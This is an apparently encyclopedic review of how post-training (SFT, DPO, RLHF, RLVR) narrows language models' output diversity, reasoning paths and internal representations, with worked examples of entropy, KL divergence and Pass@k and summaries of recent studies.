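# Representational narrowing and mode-locking in large neural networks

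## What narrowing and locking mean, and how large models are trained

Representational narrowing is a measured fall in the variety of a neural network's outputs, written reasoning, internal states or working parts during training. Mode-locking is narrowing that persists despite a new prompt, a different sampling method or further training that should undo it. Neither term has an established meaning in machine learning, and the definition of locking here is a working one. Researchers instead write about entropy collapse, diversity collapse, representation collapse and loss of plasticity (a shrinking ability to learn something new from a fixed amount of further training), each of which has its own kind of measurement. Mode-locking in neural networks takes only its name from laser physics, where it means fixing the phases of a laser's light waves relative to one another so that the laser emits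 extremely short pulses.

Most of the experiments used open language models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model's training adjusts. How far the results apply to the largest commercial models is mostly unknown.

### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can be improbable even when each token is likely. For example, an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 13 per cent.

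A model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden representation, and every layer adds an adjustment to that list. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, while MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) add the result of a calculation on the position's own numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is so small, the list has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. A final linear projection turns the last version of the list into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The list in GPT-2 small can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, which is why people speak of the "directions" a model uses.

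The RLHF Book's *Definitions* writes a model's outward behavior as a policy, π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over possible answers y to a prompt x. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. If a prompt has four possible answers, each with probability 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If one answer has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second, even though all four answers are still possible.

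In practice, researchers usually compute entropy token by token and average it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, use "entropy collapse" to mean that this average falls to a markedly low level, with the probability concentrated on a limited set of tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and found that its answers became less varied as its entropy fell. The token average is only a stand-in for the entropy of the distribution over complete answers; *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the two are different.

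### What each stage of training optimises

Pretraining comes first, uses by far the most text, and produces a base model. It adjusts the parameters to minimise the loss −Σ log P(next token | preceding tokens), which means making the training text as probable as possible. Where people have continued similar sentences in many ways, the model achieves the lowest loss by spreading its probability over those continuations.

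Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same formula but changes the data, so the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. If the examples are similar to one another, the model's answers will be too. For example, if one author or one other model wrote all the examples, the model learns that one style.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with a score. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then raises the policy's expected reward. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so the usual objective subtracts a charge:

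expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a saved reference model, often the one that SFT produced, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, Σ π log(π/π₀), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. If the reference gives each of the four answers in the example a probability of 0.25, and training moves the policy to 0.97 for one answer and 0.01 for each of the others, the divergence is 1.76 bits and the penalty is β times that. The penalty therefore works against narrowing when the reference is broad, but when the reference is already narrow, it keeps the policy close to that narrow distribution.

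Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same kind of comparison but needs no separate reward model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it minimises −log σ(β[log π(a)/π₀(a) − log π(b)/π₀(b)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This makes a more probable relative to b, with the change measured from the reference model π₀.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check. A program compares the final number with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct proofs by different methods get the same reward, and a policy that can produce both gets no more than a policy that can produce only one. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLVR runs drop the KL penalty,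 the one term that tied the policy to a broader reference model.

Models lose output diversity at different stages of post-training, and not always during RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Think loses its output diversity during SFT, while Instruct loses it during DPO. Reinforcement learning then raises Think's semantic diversity on most tasks, but in Instruct it removes 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and keeps a median of 94 per cent of the base model's diversity.

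### Long training on a narrow objective

"Continuous high-constraint optimisation", a phrase sometimes paired with narrowing, has no standard definition either. It is best read as long or repeated training against a narrow objective, and RLVR is the clearest current case. Lambert describes runs that return to the same problems for hundreds or thousands of epochs (passes through the data), whereas pretraining uses most of its text once or a few times. Chen, Shi and Liu (2026) report in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* that such continuous training often ends in entropy collapse, where the model becomes overconfident too early and its output becomes less diverse.

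Narrowing depends on the range of the training data as well as the duration of training. Jin and colleagues started with a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems and found that entropy ended lower when they trained their model on smaller subsets. Among subsets of the same size, less diverse ones usually lowered it further. Accuracy hardly fell, and training on about 600 problems gave results comparable to training on the full set. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark even though its policy has narrowed considerably.

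A model can learn without narrowing, as another run by the same group shows. The group added a term to the objective that pushed entropy back up whenever it dropped below its value before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and passed that of the run in which entropy collapsed. This was only one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task.

### Narrowing without locking

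A model has narrowed if it uses fewer options than it did before, and it is locked if it cannot easily leave the options it uses. People often confuse the two. A before-and-after comparison can show narrowing, but showing locking requires trying to widen the model's range again and failing.

Adjusting the sampling temperature is the easiest such attempt. Before the draw, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 2, the earlier distribution of 0.97 and three times 0.01 becomes roughly 0.77 and three times 0.08, and its entropy rises from 0.24 to 1.15 bits. This one setting undoes much of that policy's narrowing. If the first answer instead starts with 99.9999 per cent of the probability, it still has 99.8 per cent at T = 2, so the setting has almost no practical effect.

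The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes post-trained models as locked. It holds that preference training makes temperature "useless" because the distribution is "the same at all temperatures". Taken literally, that could be true only of a policy that puts all its probability on one option or divides it equally among several. Even as an approximation, it is a much stronger claim than the essay's other complaint, that the outputs sound alike. But it concerns only locking against changes in sampling. A policy whose outputs don't change with temperature might still give quite different answers to a reworded prompt, or recover after a little training on varied examples.

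For a policy to be locked against further training, something must stop new gradients (the signals used to decide which way to move each parameter) from widening it. One possible reason, from Chen, Shi and Liu, is that gradients shrink towards zero as entropy collapses, and learning slows. If every sampled answer to a problem is the same, training has no different answer to compare it with. This makes locking plausible but does not establish it, because gradients that are small under one objective may be large under another.

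During pretraining, by contrast, a model's behaviour can reverse quickly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo3, an open model family, with prompts in which a superficial pattern competes with the real task. One prompt lists three addition and subtraction problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 per cent on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent at 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent at 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. The paper calls this mode-hopping. A single further training step barely changed the model's answers, so a behaviour can be stable under a small update and still reverse within 20 billion tokens.

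Wen and colleagues use the word "locked" for smaller models. On a letter-counting test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 stayed near 0 per cent throughout pretraining. This looks more like a limit of capacity, which is roughly how the paper explains it. The model never showed the wider behaviour, so it did not narrow, and its persistent failure is not locking in the sense defined above.

### Four levels of measurement

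"The model has narrowed" is incomplete until it comes with a level. There are four in common use.

| Level | What varies | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers or texts given to the same prompt | Entropy; Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct |
| Written reasoning | Methods and steps on the way to an answer | Number of distinct solution methods |
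| Hidden representations | Directions over which the internal lists of numbers spread | Effective rank, a count of directions weighted by their share of the variance |
| Weights and circuits | Parameters that training changes, and groups of components that carry a behaviour | Overlap between circuits; effect of switching parts off |

Narrowing at one level does not imply narrowing at the next. A model asked for 12 × 15 may always answer 180, as the user wants, but reach it by different methods, such as 12 × 10 + 12 × 5, 15 × 10 + 15 × 2, or 6 × 30. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves all three methods, entropy falls and nothing of value is lost. If training also removes two of the methods, entropy falls further, but the model has lost correct ways to solve the problem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* argues that in RLVR generally, a drop in overall entropy may reflect fewer errors,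 less redundant wording or the loss of correct solutions, and that these can't be distinguished from the size of the drop alone. The paper therefore reserves "solution-mode collapse" for a shrinking spread over the different methods that succeed, and calls it harmful only when success over many attempts, or robustness on unfamiliar problems, declines with it.

A model can also have several internal routes for doing the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's internal connections that carry out a task. They mainly studied GPT-2 on a simple test. Given a sentence about two people, the model should favour the name of the person who receives something over that of the person who gives it. After finding one working circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had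 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Each scored 100 per cent with all other connections switched off.

That is strong evidence that more than one mechanism can produce the same answer, but weaker evidence that the intact network uses both in parallel. Removing the first circuit's connections and leaving everything else on reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than nine-tenths of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 connections shared by the two circuits matter a great deal, or the remaining connections interfere.

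*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar redundancy among single neurons in three base models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first-step question usually flipped the answer, in this example from Paris to France. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions whose answer the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

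These data weakly suggest that the levels are not wholly independent. Such alternatives existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. A sharper output may therefore tend to depend on fewer interchangeable parts. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results, and compared different questions rather than the same model before and after training.

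Redundancy also makes circuits hard to compare over time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that a search algorithm may return circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function, simply because the inputs varied. Finding a different circuit after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that training replaced the mechanism.

Outputs can also vary when the internal state does not. If a prompt asks for a random digit, a single hidden representation, the same on every run, can give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, which makes the outputs as varied as possible. In longer texts, the two levels may be more closely linked. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) traces repetitive, looping text to "geometric collapse", in which the model's internal states stay within a low-dimensional region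 as it generates. Damping the dominant directions kept generation stable down to an entropy of 0.8 nats per step, or about 2.2 effective options, whereas standard sampling typically collapsed near 2.0 nats, or about 7.4 options. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms.) Because the damping works during generation and requires no retraining, the narrowing it relieves is within a single text and evidently not locked.

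## Narrowing of outputs: entropy, variety and success over many attempts

Much of the evidence for narrowing comes from model outputs, which anyone who can sample from a model can examine. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a model may have many plausible words at every step and still write the same story each time. It may also give near-identical answers to easy problems without losing the ability to solve any of them.

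### Token entropy and the 2022 debate

An early public debate about narrowing in language models concerned token entropy. In 2022 a forum writer known as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model favoured 97 far too strongly. janus suspected RLHF. OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is closer to SFT, instead of using RLHF. janus added a correction, but other writers continued to blame RLHF.

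*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI company Conjecture, tried the prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two fine-tuned models. The reply argues that theory also predicts this, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty and two distributions that are close in KL divergence must have similar entropies. It concedes that this bound on the difference in entropy may be too loose to matter in practice.

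It claims only that RLHF causes no more collapse than other fine-tuning does, so they could both cause some. A note added later acknowledges OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. Four prompts about random numbers are also thin evidence.

One commenter raised the more basic objection that next-token entropy may be the wrong quantity to measure. A model whose stories all end in a wedding party could still have many reasonable continuations at each word, so its token entropy would look normal. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The person who replied had already tried this with an OpenAI embedding model and given up because it placed similar completions far apart.

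*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an EleutherAI study, supports the distinction. It followed a series of models through a controlled training pipeline and measured the diversity of token predictions and generated outputs separately. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A fall in token entropy at one stage of training is therefore, by itself, poor evidence about the variety of finished answers.

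### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured finished answers in two ways. They sampled K answers to each of N prompts and scored sets of answers with a diversity measure D:

per-input diversity = the average, over the N prompts, of D(the K answers to that prompt)

across-input diversity = D(one answer from each of the N prompts)

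A model has low per-input diversity if it tells the same joke whenever someone asks for one. It also has low across-input diversity if its replies all have the same tone and layout, whatever the question.

They used three versions of D. The first measures variety of wording by counting distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector, called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, so three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score 0.2. The third uses a classifier to detect whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply one another, and more contradictions mean a higher score.

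The main experiment compared SFT with RLHF on summarising Reddit posts, using LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. SFT used about 120,000 posts, and the reward model used 64,000 human comparisons. The team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after SFT, in both wording and embeddings. Summaries of different posts also varied slightly less, which Kirk and colleagues believed to be the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's texts more alike even when the prompts differ. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, either for the same post or across posts.

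As a control, they used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, with no further training. The chosen summaries were at least about as diverse across inputs as ordinary SFT output, in both wording and embeddings. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the loss of diversity across inputs, and something about the reinforcement learning must contribute.

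In models that followed general instructions, Kirk and colleagues' initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity between RLHF and SFT. They suspected their measures were at fault, because these suit short outputs and RLHF models write longer answers. They also found that a stronger KL penalty lowered per-input diversity. This is hard to reconcile with the Conjecture reply's expectation that staying close to a reference model preserves entropy, although the reference here was the SFT model, not the base model. Every comparison also used SFT as the baseline, so the results don't measure any diversity lost between the base model and SFT.

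### Noise and differences of opinion

Varied answers can come from different points of view or from one point of view with random noise added. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) built a test to distinguish these cases in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. It uses earlier data from people who picked a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later picked again. The difference between a person's two picks measures internal variability, and the difference between people's picks measures population variability. The two are about equal if everyone has the same spread of associations for a word, but internal variability is lower if people's views really differ.

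The score for a word is |internal − population| / √2, averaged over people. Internal is the perceptual distance between one person's two colour picks for the word, and population is the perceptual distance between different people's picks. If these distances are 20 and 42, the score is about 15.6. The human average was 15.82. Raising the temperature increases both distances, so it need not raise the score.

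Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people per model by using higher temperatures, invented biographies (race, gender, home town, age, job), and irrelevant or scrambled text placed before the question. A second task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that the group held more than one concept of a word. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

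None of the ten models, all with 7 billion parameters, reached human diversity on these tasks. The models formed five pairs, each with one model trained on preferences and one not, and the preference-trained model was generally less diverse. Four of the five pairs used AI-generated preferences, so the result is more about preference training than about human raters in particular. Llama 2's base model, which had no preference training, also fell short of human diversity. Part of the gap between the models and the people whose writing they learned from therefore exists without preference training, which adds to it.

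### Shared meaning, different wording

A model's wording can become more varied while its meaning becomes less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applied the three kinds of measure used by Kirk and colleagues to 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, on 15 tasks. On story writing, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only repeated phrases would conclude that training had made the stories more varied. The contradiction measure, however, suggests that the stories still differed logically from one another.

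The rise in wording variety may be partly due to repetition in the base model's answers. Base models easily fall into repetition, and the study sampled every model at temperature 0.6, below the base model's recommended setting of 1.0. The fall in variety of meaning is harder to attribute to this problem. Across tasks, embedding diversity dropped from 0.32 to about 0.12, and the Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar answers among the 16 sampled, dropped from about 3.4 to 1.8. Readers might still prefer the trained models' stories, which a language model acting as judge chose over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

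Removing wrong answers also lowers diversity, so the same study recomputed diversity among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about format, 83 per cent of the drop remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38 per cent remained. Most of the narrowing on IFEval was therefore a loss of variety among correct answers, whereas on MBPP most of it came from producing fewer wrong ones.

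Comparisons between models raise the same problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) mapped the style of reviews by six language models, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that different models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts. In their best-known example, they pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models to a request for a metaphor involving time, and found two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The two findings are compatible because models can phrase the same idea in recognisably different ways. A single similarity score for whole texts mixes the idea with the phrasing.

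Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested that score in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues had counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as convergence, and compared it with a median of about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. But responses to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a chatty tone even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original baseline implied.

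Labelling each response by its idea shows variety more clearly than similarity scores do. Of the 2,150 responses from 43 open models that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2 per cent used the river, 3.3 per cent used weaving, and the rest were spread across other rare ideas. Embedding scores can also mislead in the other direction. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

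People might favour the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) does compare models with people. Mathematics problems written by six models were 41 to 112 per cent more similar to one another in meaning, as measured by embeddings, than problems written by people, and overlapped 73 to 136 per cent more in wording. In feedback on essays, 56 per cent of the models' comments were corrections, against 25 per cent of the human ones. All these comparisons are of finished models, so they can't by themselves show that outputs narrowed during training.

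### Success over many attempts

For problems with a checkable answer, we can use Pass@k without deciding which outputs count as different. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of this chance over its problems.

A base model might solve one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.02. After training, it might solve the first with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.

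| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The trained model is much better with one attempt. The base model is slightly ahead at four attempts, and with 256 it almost certainly solves both problems, because 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ is about 0.994, while the trained model can solve only the first.

However, a fall in Pass@k at a fixed k may mean that a solution has become very rare rather than impossible. Suppose training had left the model with a 0.001 probability of solving the second problem on each attempt, instead of 0. Pass@256 would be about 0.61, still far below the base model's, but with 5,000 attempts the trained model would also reach 0.997.

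Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate Pass@k from samples. If a model gives c correct answers in n attempts, the obvious estimate is 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, but on average it comes out too low. The standard unbiased estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimator gives 0.5, whereas the obvious formula gives 0.41. When n equals k, the estimator is simply 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky sample can decide a hard problem.

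Pass@k and diversity of meaning often diverge. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the final Olmo 3 models' outputs had narrowed so sharply that 16 attempts at a problem gave only about 1.3 effectively different answers. Yet every model in the study, including the base model, solved 94 to 97 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so hardly any problems had been lost. Think was also far more reliable than the base model, solving 93 per cent of the problems in a single attempt compared with 56 per cent.

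### When base models overtake trained ones

Losses appear on harder problems and with more attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. For code and visual reasoning, the study added models with 7 and 14 billion. RLVR models did better when k was small, but their starting models caught up and usually passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RLVR version at k = 128.

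One run shows how the gap develops. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection using GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. They tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, Pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, Pass@256 | MATH500, Pass@1 | MATH500, Pass@256 |
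|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in Pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. By then, Pass@256 had hardly changed, and on MATH500 it was higher than the base model's. The next 300 steps raised Pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test by about 3 points but lowered Pass@256 by more than 4. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Because of this timing, the loss can look like overtraining, which is how *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) interprets it.

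The group also compared six RLVR algorithms, and the results are more favorable to RLVR than the headline finding. All six beat the base model's Pass@256 on MATH500, and three matched or slightly beat it on the Omni-MATH test. Differences of a point or less may be noise, but the results suggest that RLVR need not reduce coverage (the share of problems a model can solve at all) and that the length of the training run matters.

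Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little there. The pattern was the same on code, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

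They go further and conclude that RLVR models use only reasoning paths that their base models already had. The evidence for this is weaker. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a listed range of coding problems, though, the RLVR model solved one that its starting model had missed. A more direct test showed that the base model assigned quite high probability to the RLVR model's answers, but it covered only two problems. Distillation, which here means training on worked solutions from a stronger model, raised Pass@k above the base model's at every k measured, so a 7-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to solve more problems than its base version can.

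### Entropy, coverage and misplaced confidence

Low entropy evidently does not fully explain the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. On AMC 2023, another competition set, this took a change from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's.

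Jin and colleagues also found only a loose link between entropy and success, which varied by benchmark. While training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, they computed the rank correlation between entropy and Pass@64, which would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together. It was 0.59 on AMC 2023 and 0.57 on Minerva, but 0.13 on AIME 2024 and −0.32 on a test of instruction following. On a coding benchmark, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89, so accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell, even though the model trained only on mathematics.

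Miscalibration was a more consistent problem. A well-calibrated model should give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones, so that a user can treat its confidence as a rough guide. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally did this before RLVR. Afterwards it gave higher probability to both correct and wrong answers, and the gap between them shrank, which can make a narrowed model's errors harder to spot from its probabilities. Jin and colleagues then changed the training objective to push entropy down or up, and found that overconfidence was worse where entropy collapse was more severe. Because they set the pressure on entropy themselves, this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, although it comes from one model.

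### How far the ceiling extends

Yue and colleagues describe the base model's capacity as an upper bound on what current RLVR can reach. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, so their results can't show whether the bound holds for much larger models.

Even for the models they tested, training may have added something new although the solutions were already in the base model. A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible text is somewhere in its distribution. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would produce a solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. Only solutions found within a practical number of attempts matter, and on long tasks the number needed falls steeply as accuracy at each step improves. Suppose a proof needs 40 independent choices and a base model makes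 each one correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises each chance to 0.95, the model will succeed about 13 per cent of the time, even though the base model could already make each choice correctly.

In that case RLVR would raise Pass@256 from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the opposite of its effect on the competition problems. Training could not start with the 40-step proof, because no sampled attempt would earn a reward, but training on shorter problems could make the model more reliable at the same choices. Yue and colleagues studied problems that a base model can often solve within a few hundred attempts, so training could add little coverage and might reduce it. They leave open whether a model could surpass its base with much longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment.

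## Narrowing of written reasoning steps

A model that solves a problem on every attempt gets the same Pass@k whether it uses one method or ten. To measure narrowing in written reasoning, researchers have to turn free text into routes they can count. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) does this for both complete solutions ("trajectories") and single sentences.

They compared four kinds of model at each of three sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters): a Qwen2.5 base model, an RLVR model trained from it, an SFT model trained on solutions by the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and an SFT model with further reinforcement learning. The main tests were the competition sets AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The 7-billion-parameter models also wrote short Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark.

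### Counting distinct solutions

Each model wrote 256 solutions to every mathematics problem at temperature 0.6. Matsutani and colleagues separated correct solutions from incorrect ones and compared those within each group in pairs, using a score called chrF that measures overlap in short runs of characters. If P is the share of the first text's runs that occur in the second, and R is the share of the second's that occur in the first, then

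chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

The score depends on which text comes first, so they averaged the scores from both orders. With shares of 0.5 and 0.8, the scores are 0.71 and 0.54, which average to 0.63, or 63 on a scale of 100. A clustering method then merged groups of solutions whose average similarity was at least 60, and each remaining cluster counted as one distinct trajectory.

Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct incorrect trajectories, whether it started from a base model or an SFT model. It usually reduced the number of distinct correct ones too. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that this is why base models catch up in Pass@k at large k. SFT added correct trajectories but left many incorrect ones. They argue that these effects explain why applying SFT first and reinforcement learning second works well.

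The fall in distinct incorrect trajectories is weaker evidence of narrowing than the fall in distinct correct ones, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers and more correct answers to sort into clusters. But in Llama-3.1-8B, distinct correct trajectories increased after reinforcement learning, perhaps because the trained model gave more correct answers.

Character overlap also measures wording, which can differ even when two solutions take a similar approach. Two wrong solutions by the 7-billion-parameter RLVR model to an AIME geometry problem are almost identical, with the same chain of formulas and the same answer, 157. Two wrong solutions by the SFT model have a similarity of only 29.56, yet both start from the equality of two tangents, bring in the same theorem about circles and mention using coordinates. The results held when Matsutani and colleagues changed the threshold or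 replaced chrF with BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words, but BLEU has the same weakness.

### Hubs in the reasoning graph

For the finer analysis, they split every solution into sentences and used a sentence encoder to encode each one as an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They grouped the sentences of all four models into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster is a node in a graph, and each move from one sentence to the next is an edge. A solution is a path through the graph, and a model's 256 paths for a given problem form its reasoning graph.

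They measured three properties of each node: how often solutions visit it, how many other nodes it connects to (its degree), and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others (its betweenness centrality). When they ranked the nodes from highest to lowest, each property fell roughly exponentially:

log₁₀ X(R) = α − βR

Here X(R) is the value at rank R, α is a constant and β is the decay rate. A higher β means solutions depend more on a few hub steps. If a graph has 2,000 nodes and β is 0.001 for visits, the 100 most visited nodes receive about 21 per cent of all visits. Their share rises to 44 per cent if β is 2.5 times as high and falls to 9 per cent if β is a third as high.

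Matsutani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the decay of visits, degree and centrality about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT reduced it to about a third. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the models used existing steps. The RLVR models' visits to each node were fairly close to those of their base models, whereas SFT changed them much more.

β still rose after reinforcement learning and fell after SFT when Matsutani and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024 with 1,000 and 3,000 clusters, another distance measure and another sentence encoder. It is less clear what a node represents. One cluster contains sentences that substitute a value into an equation, a step that solutions by quite different methods may share. A model that relies more on such a hub has narrowed the steps it uses, but it has not necessarily lost a method.

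Solution length makes the SFT result harder to interpret. The SFT models wrote much longer solutions, and a longer solution can visit more nodes, which by itself would flatten the curve. At the two smaller sizes, the base and RLVR models were also limited to 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the others. This difference in limits does not affect the comparison between base and RLVR models.

The compared models also came from several groups that had trained them on different data, and Matsutani and colleagues did not control for this. They saw the same pattern in one 1.5-billion-parameter SFT model that they trained themselves, with a single example solution per problem. But its examples also came from stronger models, so the expansion may be due as much to those models as to SFT. Output diversity fell during SFT in the Olmo 3 Think models, so imitation does not always broaden a model.

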